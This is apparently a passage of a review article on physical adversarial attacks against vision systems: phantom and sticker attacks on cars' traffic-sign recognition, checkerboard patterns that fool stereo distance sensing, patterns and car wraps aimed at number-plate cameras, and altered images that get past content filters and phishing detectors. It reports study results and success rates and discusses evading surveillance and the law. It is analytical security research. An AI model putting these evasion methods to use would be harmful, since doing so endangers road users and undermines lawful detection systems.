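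In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed cars ordinary pictures of people and signs instead of computed patterns. They called these pictures phantoms because they had no depth. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X on cruise control braked from 18 to 14 mph. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for half a second and played the advertisement on a television that stood in for a digital billboard. A Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance system, issued false notifications in response to similar phantoms.

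A driver could easily miss the half-second stop sign because it appears briefly, though anyone who looked at the right moment would recognise it. In a separate test with a projector, a Model X registered every stop sign shown for more than about 0.4 seconds. An attacker who can choose when to show an image therefore has less need to make it faint.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that the Mobileye 630 PRO treated a road sign pictured in a printed advertisement as a real one because it ignored signs' colour and surroundings.

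The researchers in the Tesla and McAfee projects used optimisation and then found that plain stickers or tape were enough to change how a car drove. This agrees with Gilmer and colleagues' view that an attacker would usually have an easier method. But each project tested only one or two kinds of car, and none measured how often its attack would succeed on an ordinary road. In an earlier version of the phantom paper, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks of this general kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild", and attributed this to the attacker's risk of exposure.

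### What happens after the detector

A car can still stop at a junction if its detector misses the stop sign in one frame, because later stages also affect what the car does. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, a planner chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller works the brakes. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would still have an effect after these stages.

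The researchers tested RP2, the sticker method described earlier, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They printed full-size altered signs, set them up beside a road and filmed them with a phone from distances of 45 metres down to 4. They divided these distances into nine ranges and measured how often a detector found the sign in each. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and randomly removed its detections of the sign at the same rate as the real detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from the Chinese company Baidu's driving software and a controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

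The researchers tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each case. The car never ran the stop sign. The same attacks succeeded 5.2% to 71.2% of the time when tested on the detector alone, averaging about 45%.

The tracker explains much of the difference. It drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames, for example six. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. At distances of 15 to 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered with SIB in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of six in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

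The success rates on detectors were also misleading. The 71.2% is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign altered with RP2, averaged over the nine ranges. But YOLOv2, an old detector, could not find even an unaltered stop sign more than 20 metres away. It missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, averaged the same way, so the stickers added only 4.8 percentage points.

The attacks failed partly because their designers had not considered how a car approaches a sign. In a camera image, a sign of real width L at distance D appears

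s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. At a constant speed v, with η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent width is

η · f · L / (v · s²)

A car therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign around 30 pixels wide as around 60. Earlier attackers had weighted every size equally when computing their patterns. They had also included distances too short for the car to stop, where hiding the sign no longer matters. Wang and colleagues corrected both mistakes and ran the simulation again. The table shows how often the car ran the sign, excluding speeds at which it did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign.

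| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (with extra smoothing) |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The later stages of a driving system therefore do not guarantee protection. They defeated attacks aimed at a detector alone, but were much less effective against patterns designed for the whole car. With gentler braking, even the original FTE pattern made the car run the sign in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker settings, though it never did with harder braking.

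The researchers also simulated a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with a pattern from earlier research and 82% with their redesigned one. They give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so how many of these collisions the patterns caused is unclear. At 30 and 35 mph, the car with YOLOv2 hit the pedestrian every time with either pattern, which could simply mean that the detector detected people too late.

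All of these attacks were white-box, and the driving was simulated. The researchers proposed testing commercial systems such as Tesla's next.

### Three attacks on four production models

Members of the same group did so in a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which four, but they give a list of five that includes them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

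The researchers tested RP2, SIB and FTE again because these were the only sign-hiding attacks that had been shown to transfer between models in physical tests. They computed a pattern for each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the six resulting patterns transferring to the cars' own systems. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of pattern and function.

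The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a researcher drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign while passing it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

| Car and sign | Keeps the sign in memory? | Combinations that always worked | Combinations that never worked |
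|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 | 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 | 6 |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The successes were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, both against the second car's recognition of stop signs. FTE failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle with it.

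The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in transfer tests in the three original papers. The original papers mostly counted frames in which a research detector missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past it. The lower figure is more relevant to a driver. But the second car had a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. Stickers computed without any knowledge of that car hid a stop sign from it every time. The two successful methods had transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% in the original papers, so that car was easier to fool than the research models.

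### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the software has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position, however long this takes. To test for this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, covered the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as though the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker would typically have dropped the sign within three seconds.

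This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the software could register it. To make the software register a sign that does not exist, one success is enough. Suppose the software has m chances to register a sign during the approach, and an attack succeeds on each chance with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₘ. If the chances are independent,

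P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(fake sign registers) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The software has m = d / (v · t) chances to register a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to register a sign. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so if registering a sign takes 0.22 seconds, the software has ten chances over that distance.

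If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance keeps it hidden for the whole approach in only about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). At a 50% success rate, that falls to about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). A fake sign that is detected 50% of the time on each chance registers at least once in about 99.9% of approaches (1 − 0.5¹⁰). A test that averaged over frames would score both of these attacks at 50%.

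An attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next, because consecutive frames show nearly the same view under the same light. The chances of success in each frame are therefore not fully independent, so hiding a sign is somewhat easier than the formula implies, and faking one is somewhat harder.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to re-score the three attacks on research detectors. They filmed printed signs from up to 30 metres away and averaged the estimates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and registration times of up to one second. The white-box columns show results for the detector each pattern was computed on, and the transfer columns show averages for six other detectors.

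| Attack | White-box, frames hidden | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, frames hidden | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE scored very low in the white-box test because each almost always failed over some range of distances. FTE, for example, hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and one such gap is enough for the software to register the sign. SIB also has a version that creates a fake stop sign. By the same method, its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in transfer, far higher than for hiding a sign.

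The re-scoring also changes how much technical improvements appear to help. SIB's inventors had proposed placing a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this design to a fake sign made with RP2, average success per frame rose by about 22%. Success over the whole approach was already 98.2% without it, and rose to 100%.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars. No attack worked on the first car, which did not keep signs in memory, and the only car that any attack fooled did keep them. Some patterns probably failed to transfer. The researchers do not claim to know why the second car was so vulnerable to altered stop signs.

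The tests have other limits, some of which may make the cars look safer than they are. A slow car's software has more time to detect the sign. By the researchers' formula, software that makes ten detection attempts at 30 mph would make 60 at 5 mph. An attack that works 99% of the time against each attempt would hide the sign in about 90% of approaches at 30 mph, but only about 55% at 5 mph. Some of the attacks that failed in the car park might therefore have worked on a road.

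The attack methods were also old, and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because none of the original teams had published its code. In white-box tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE worked about as well as the originals, and their version of SIB worked better. They did not try the patterns that some of them had redesigned for a moving car in 2023, because no one had shown that these could transfer.

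The researchers ran each combination only three times, and three failures out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Together, the unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs, which is stronger evidence that these attacks seldom work on such cars, at least in sunshine and at walking pace or slightly faster. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of only four.

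Finally, the study scored what appeared on a dashboard display. A driver who sees a stop sign can still stop if the display misses it. A driverless car lacks that safeguard, but it may have other information, such as a detailed map that already includes the sign. The car-park tests provide little evidence about that case because the signs were temporary, so no map could have included them.

### Generated signs and other attacks from 2025 and 2026

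In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions, to make fake signs that people do not recognise. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the picture during generation so that a detector reports a chosen sign. It also penalises features that would reveal the sign to a person, such as the word "STOP".

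The method exploits detectors' tendency to recognise a stop sign more by its outline and red colour, and less by its text, than people do. When the researchers left the text out of a generated stop sign, only 19% of people recognised it, but the detector still did 82% of the time. Leaving out the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%, and leaving out the colour reduced it to 69%.

DiffSign was tested on two production cars. The researchers drove each car past the printed pictures ten times for each arrangement, with the picture either directly ahead or to one side. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site to clear any remembered sign, so that one success would not be counted several times. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%, far higher than the 6.67% for hiding signs. This difference is expected because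 the cars remember signs, so a hiding attack fails if the car detects the sign even once.

The DiffSign pictures are perceptible, though the paper's introduction uses the word "imperceptible". Of 121 survey participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Most participants could therefore see something unusual, even if they did not see a road sign. A printed advertisement containing an ordinary sign had already fooled a Mobileye product in 2022. DiffSign adds disguise, which matters only if someone would otherwise recognise the fake and remove it.

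Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, so they did not show that either production car would brake. The simulated car stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign in all ten runs and never for fakes made with earlier methods. The detector recognised SIB's fake only from about 15 metres away, too late to affect the car's decision, but recognised DiffSign's from 30 metres. Detecting a fake sign once is therefore not enough if it happens too late, and the memory formula does not account for this.

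Other recent attacks have not been tested on a production car. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of the target car and shows it a series of computed patches, each chosen to steer it a particular way. In the CARLA simulator, the attack led the target to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The only physical tests used a small model car. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses pictures that look like real objects from one viewpoint, and reports success in every frame when the simulated car was 7 to 8 metres away in sunny or cloudy weather. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds, so it could not stop in time even if it braked at once.

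*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) compares small digital perturbations with fake lane lines from a projector. The perturbations changed pixels after the camera had recorded them, as in the Tesla wiper experiment, whereas the projector needed no access to the vehicle's data. People could see the projected lines, which exploited the model's intended task of following lane lines.

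The most recent work concerns distance instead of labels. According to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), plain stripes or a checkerboard can upset vehicles that judge distance with two cameras. Such a system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. The nearer the point, the larger the shift:

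distance = f · B / shift

Here B is the gap between the cameras, and f is again the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 30 centimetres, a point 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the point lies on a stripe in a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, the software may match it with the next stripe, measure a shift of 30 pixels and place the point only 10 metres away.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the vehicle behind judged part of it to be close enough to trigger automatic braking, though it was farther away. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They tested the attack and their proposed defences in simulations and with a real vehicle at the university's own test site, but the university does not name a production model. The pattern is visible, and an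 ordinary striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker. Rampazzi said that this makes it "a safety problem" and not only a question of sophisticated attackers.

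## Patterns made to defeat number-plate cameras

Gilmer and colleagues also considered drivers who want to avoid traffic-camera fines. An earlier paper had suggested that such drivers could use a number plate with a computed pattern that would make software misread the plate but that a police officer would not notice. Gilmer and colleagues doubted this would help, because people can review the photographs and a driver who gets someone else's fine can contest it in court. A misreading would therefore only ensure that somebody looked at the picture. The researchers expected drivers to prefer methods that also defeat human reviewers, such as a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or simulated mud.

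That reasoning fits cameras that issue fines, but many American police forces now use cameras that log every passing car. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. In a typical plate reader, one network finds the plate in the picture and another reads the characters. The system stores the number with the time and place, and often the car's make and colour. Police can search these records for a car's past movements, or receive an alert when a car on a watch list passes. *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier) describes a lawsuit over 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. According to the suit, they logged one man 526 times between mid-February and early July, though there was no warrant for his arrest.

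Nobody looks at most of these records, so the 2018 objection largely fails for this kind of camera. If the software misses a plate, there is no fine to contest and no reason for anyone to open the picture. If it misreads the plate, it files the sighting under another number. (A driver would be unlucky if that number were on the watch list, because the police might then stop the car.)

An inconspicuous pattern has an advantage over mud or a cover because police officers may stop a driver whose plate they cannot read. Hiding a change from people is most useful when, as here, they see the plate but seldom check whether the software read it correctly. The pattern need not be strictly imperceptible, since an officer has no clean photograph of the plate for comparison and would probably ignore a few specks. But it gives no protection from an investigator who opens a stored picture and reads the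 plate by eye.

### Benn Jordan's plate pattern

Benn Jordan, a musician who makes YouTube videos about technology, tried to make a pattern that would defeat number-plate cameras and showed his results in a video that beSpacific dates to 26 August 2025. He objected to private companies logging people's movements without a warrant, but not to police officers reading plates.

According to the transcript on Coconote, Jordan tested Rekor Scout, Plate Recognizer, OpenALPR and a reader based on the detector YOLO v11. He built his own camera unit, whose camera matched the specifications of the daytime camera in a Motorola police reader. In low-speed tests, some patterns made a system misread the plate or fail to register it, while others did not work. Jordan said many patterns had succeeded but gave no success rate.

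The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* calls the noise invisible, but Jordan joked about telling a police officer that the marks were mud. He described the printed patterns as training data for a later model, whose patterns would ideally be invisible. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* describes a decal with small dots that most people would probably miss. Neither article mentions a test of whether people notice the pattern, so it is best classed as visible but unsuspicious.

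None of the four systems was Flock's. Jordan said that his lawyer had advised him against showing any Flock hardware, and that Flock's contracts forbid customers to take the cameras apart or reverse-engineer them. He could describe Flock's software only in general terms, as "an image segmentation model or something similar" followed by a network that reads text. It is unknown whether his patterns would work on it. Patterns computed on public detectors seldom worked in the tests on production cars, which gives some reason to doubt that his would. He had also rebuilt only the daytime half of the Motorola reader, which uses a second camera and an infrared flash at night.

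### A measured test on an open-source reader

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) report the success rates that Jordan's video lacks. They designed a printed border to go around one car's plate and used it to attack fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose parameters they could fully access. They photographed the car from many distances and angles, in sunlight, at dusk, and at night with and without a flash.

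Across all the photographs, the border reduced the number of correct readings by 49.2%. The reduction was 60% in full sunlight, compared with 72.5% when the researchers inserted the border into image files. A second border, meant to make the software report one particular false number, succeeded in 13.8% of photographs. At night with a flash, the first border instead raised the rate of correct readings by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the border helped the software locate the plate, which the flash had made easy to read.

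The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software. Gilmer and colleagues had listed the expertise needed to compute a pattern as one of its disadvantages, and that disadvantage has clearly shrunk. However, a driver would still need either the parameters of the camera's model or a pattern computed on another model that also worked on the camera's. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test the attack on commercial plate readers because they did not want to enable real harm. They also say that their border looks very unnatural to a person.

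A 60% reduction sounds large, but a driver passes many cameras. If the border worked equally well on Flock's cameras in all conditions, they would still have logged the man in Norfolk about 210 times. Suppose that a car passes four cameras a day and each has a 60% chance of missing it. If the chances are independent, the probability of staying out of the records for a whole week is

0.6²⁸ ≈ 0.0000006,

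or less than one in a million. Even with a 95% chance of escaping each camera, it is only about 24%. As with the hidden stop signs, one failure is enough to defeat an attacker who must never be seen. Somebody who merely dislikes having a complete record of their movements would gain more from the same pattern, because every missed sighting makes the record less complete.

### Florida's plate law

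In its article on Jordan's decal, Carscoops warned that drivers who used it in Florida could go to jail under a law that took effect on 1 October 2025. According to The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), the governor approved the bill on 19 May, three months before Jordan published the video, so the legislature was not reacting to it.

Two parts of the law could apply to a computed pattern. The first, in Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), amends an existing section on altered and obscured plates. The section bans attaching material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the plate's legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record any detail on it. A knowing violation used to be a noncriminal traffic infraction and is now a second-degree misdemeanor. The wording does not distinguish between human and machine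 readers, so it could well cover a pattern that stops only software from reading the plate. It could also cover a border like the one in the Texas study, which Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue is legal in Texas. Marsey (2025), in *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*, notes that the section is nearly unchanged apart from the penalty, so this breadth is not new.

The second part creates a new offence, which appears in The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025). It covers any "manual, electronic, or mechanical device" designed or adapted to be installed on a vehicle for one of four purposes:

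- switching between plates;
- flipping a plate out of view;
- interfering with the legibility or detectability of its main features;
- interfering with the ability to record them.

Buying or possessing such a device is a second-degree misdemeanor, and making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanor. Using one to help commit a crime, or to escape afterwards, is a third-degree felony. Jordan's decal has a forbidden purpose, but it is less clear whether a printed sticker counts as a device. That question does not arise under the amended section, which applies to any material.

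The police appear to have been targeting simpler methods. FOX 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law* reports that law enforcement agencies described the targets as tinted covers and devices that hide plates completely. The public argument was mostly about decorative frames, and the state's motor-vehicle department issued a memo to clarify enforcement after complaints on social media, according to Jacksonville Today's *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida* (2025).

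Carscoops mentions no one police had charged over a computed pattern, and no such case appears to have been reported since. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses one, because an officer who does not notice a pattern has no reason to stop the car.

A driver who knowingly obscures a plate with mud, a cover or a pattern now risks a criminal charge. This has made a pattern that officers overlook more attractive relative to mud and covers, provided it works.

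### The wrapped Toyota

The first reported test on a Flock camera used a pattern that covered the whole car. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that uses AI to generate patterns meant to stop surveillance software from detecting people and vehicles. He presented the project in August 2026 at Def Con, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, had already covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

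Early coverage repeated the claim before anyone outside the project could check it. Carscoops, for example, ran the headline *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026). Swearingen also said that he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) took this to mean that the patterns could fool Flock cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI's software. The tests don't show this, because a product may use a different or modified model and combine it with other checks. Swearingen may also have needed different patterns for different detectors. He told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others, and that he was still looking for one that worked across many.

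Donut Media released its film a few weeks later, and the result was much narrower than the claim. In the test described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, the camera's software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only when this figure reaches 75%, and Carscoops gives no other source for that threshold. With the pattern over the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view, the camera did not trigger.

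This was a success against a deployed product, since a camera that does not trigger leaves no record to search. But Carscoops does not say how many times the team repeated the run, and it mentions no comparison with a plain wrap over the same surfaces. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. Windows are among the features that make a car recognisable, so covering them in a single colour might also have lowered the software's confidence, as plain grey patches did in Wu and colleagues' tests on people.

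Carscoops' account of the film includes no response from Flock, and no independent team appears to have repeated the test. So far, the evidence that a computed pattern works against a Flock camera is one filmed demonstration by people with an interest in its success, using a car that nobody could safely drive.

### What people did to the cameras instead

Opponents of the cameras more often attack the hardware. Anderson reports that, according to a review of local news by the broadcaster NPR, people had vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states by August 2026, stealing them, sawing them down, ramming them with cars, shooting at them and covering them in paint and stickers. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke stood beside a camera several times a week and blocked its view with a sign taped to a roof rake. These methods work whatever model the camera runs, and disabling a camera stops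 it from logging anyone, while a pattern hides at most one car. Vandals take a legal risk, and Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said they were committing a felony.

There is no comparable count of covered or muddy plates. Florida's lawmakers evidently thought devices that switch or flip plates were common enough to name in a statute, but the statute is weak evidence of how many drivers use them.

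Other opponents went to their local councils. Anderson cites the campaign group DeFlock, which counted at least 100 cities that had switched off their cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. By October the dispute had reached state legislatures, and Lartey (2026) reports in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* that their responses included bans. Flock also announced that it would cut its standard storage period from a month to a week. Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that police can still choose a longer period, and that Flock will keep data longer for searches tied to a numbered case. Where the new standard applies, though, it removes about three-quarters of each driver's stored history, which is more than the printed border could have kept out of the records even in full sunlight.

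Even people who want to confuse the software have had a simpler option than a computed perturbation. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothing by the designer Kate Rose, also shown at Def Con, with prints that look like number plates. A plate reader that picks up the clothing is working as intended. As with road signs, adding a false object to the record is easier than hiding a real one.

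### How the patterns fare on the four tests

Some of these patterns still worked after being printed and photographed, but they relied on visible marks, and the most thoroughly measured pattern was conspicuous. None of the experiments shows that an imperceptible change to a plate would work against a roadside camera.

The wrapped Yaris is the only one of these cases in which a pattern reportedly changed what a Flock camera did. It passes the second test only weakly, because the windows were covered and the comparison is missing. The relevant measure for a driver is how often a car appears in the database over weeks of ordinary driving, and nobody has published that for any pattern.

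Jordan and Swearingen clearly had the motive that the third test requires. Both worked on the problem because they objected to being tracked, and Swearingen's appeal for $5,000 had raised more than $40,000, according to Fast Company Middle East. Blaze Media (2026) reports on another project, Max Harari's Scarecrow, which is meant to evade plate readers without breaking any law. But they were all demonstrating or proposing methods. Jordan asked viewers not to put his patterns on their cars, and there is no documented case of a driver routinely using one to avoid a deployed camera.

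The car wrap fails the fourth test because anyone willing to drive such a conspicuous car could cover the plate more cheaply. A plate pattern could pass if it reliably defeated a deployed reader and officers overlooked it, since mud and covers do not offer that combination. Gilmer and colleagues' prediction would then be wrong for cameras that log every car. But nobody has yet shown that a pattern officers would overlook works on the cameras Flock has installed.

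## What recorded attackers did and what practitioners report

Few drivers, if any, use computed patterns on their license plates, but many people try to get pictures and web pages past automated filters, and researchers have collected thousands of their files. Imperceptible perturbations should suit these attackers well. They submit their files directly to the software, so the pattern doesn't have to survive a printer or a camera, and the result must look attractive or convincing to people.

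### Pictures altered to get past content filters

Yuan, Tang and colleagues studied pornographic pictures that spammers post on Chinese social media to advertise sexual apps, gambling sites and drugs (*Stealthy Porn*, 2019). The platforms forbid such pictures and automated detectors scan for them, so the spammers alter the pictures before posting them. Between March and August 2018, the researchers downloaded 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service.

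Their program kept any picture that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details. It then located each person in the picture and classified that region separately, so that alterations elsewhere had less effect. Finally, it ran the picture through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the picture if at least one missed it. This produced 4,353 images, which the researchers sorted by type of alteration.

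| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture, such as brickwork | 132 | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent layers | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because spammers combined methods, and 816 images used at least three methods. People could see the alterations clearly. The alterations worked because the detectors relied partly on skin colour, which greyscale removes, and on the edges of shapes, which noise and blur disturb.

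Each detector caught between 28% and 40% of the images, and 35.6% of the images evaded all four. These figures exaggerate the spammers' success, because the study counted only pictures that had already evaded at least one detector. But when the researchers applied five of the methods to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, Google's and Yahoo's detectors became much less reliable.

Yuan and colleagues also searched the collection for imperceptible perturbations by looking for clean-looking pictures that all four detectors had missed. They found none. To check that their program would have detected such pictures, they made 200 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, and the program detected 196.

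This is unusually good evidence because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing anything. But the researchers looked for pictures that had defeated four detectors at once, so they could have missed a perturbation aimed at one. A spammer needs to defeat only the platform's filter, and a faint perturbation computed against one detector often fails against others.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. If a share p of the images had carried imperceptible perturbations, the chance of finding none among n independent images would be

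(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 4,353, this probability falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.07%. But the images were far from independent. The largest campaign had 1,325 images, 1,238 of them versions of one picture. The researchers identified 19 campaigns with more than ten images each, and with n = 19 the limit on p rises to about 15%. The search therefore makes it very unlikely that most of these campaigns used imperceptible perturbations, but one in ten could have done so without the search finding any.

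Some of the spammers' habits resemble the attack Goodfellow described in his dissent, in which the attacker finds one error and repeats it. On Tieba, 251 accounts posted a single image 4,171 times. Although such images got past the filter, by the end of August 2018 Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted them.

The spammers also altered their QR codes. Of 1,430 codes, 595 could not be read by a common open-source scanner but still worked in WeChat, the messaging app the intended customers used. This suggests that some spammers tested their files against particular software, which is most of what a black-box attack requires. They had the motive and some of the skill for such an attack, but anyone could see their changes.

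The study covers two Chinese platforms in one year. In a smaller check of Twitter, where the rules on such content were looser, the researchers found only six altered pictures among 80,000.

### Re-cut videos and traffic cones

Simple editing also defeats software that looks for copies of a known file. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The company counted more than 800 visibly different versions. Some uploaders had re-cut the video or filmed it from a screen, while other versions were broadcasters' excerpts rather than attempts at evasion. The pirates who crop boxing matches rely on the same weakness.

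In 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed driverless taxis found that they could immobilise one by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The method works even if the car labels everything correctly, because stopping for an object on the bonnet is cautious behaviour, and it requires no knowledge of the car's software.

### Phishing pages that a commercial detector doubted

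A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another well-known company to collect visitors' passwords. It has to convince visitors while evading automated detection. A crude alteration made to evade detection may drive away some victims, which an imperceptible one would avoid, so phishing is one of the few crimes in which a faint perturbation has an obvious advantage.

The best-known evidence on what phishers do comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which presents three case studies from industry. One concerns a security company's detector that uses deep learning to compare pages with those of known brands. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a system works. The system treats a page identical to a brand's own as harmless. Otherwise, it measures how closely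 the page resembles each brand's. It flags a close resemblance as phishing, lets through a page that resembles none of them, and queues doubtful cases for human analysts. The phisher therefore has to lower the measured resemblance without losing the visitor's trust.

In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Two researchers examined 100 of the remaining pages and tried to work out what had caused the uncertain results. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts, which include 25 pages with the company's name in the wrong style, 23 with a blurry logo, 20 with cropping, 16 with no company name and 13 with no logo. The counts also cover different or stretched logos, patterned backgrounds and disguised "Log in" labels.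 They add up to 147 because some pages had several of these features.

The 100 pages don't show how common these crude changes were among the 9,000, because the researchers had already set most of those aside. It is also unclear how many changes were deliberate. A phisher may have blurred a logo on purpose or just copied a small image and enlarged it. Only a deliberate change makes the page an adversarial example, and nobody can establish intent without asking the phisher.

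Apruzzese and colleagues see these pages as examples of tactics that criminals have used for decades and that still work on modern systems. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* treats the same pages as a sign that attackers "are turning to AML techniques" (adversarial machine learning). The two works differ mostly in what they call the changes, and neither reports a page with changes that people could not see.

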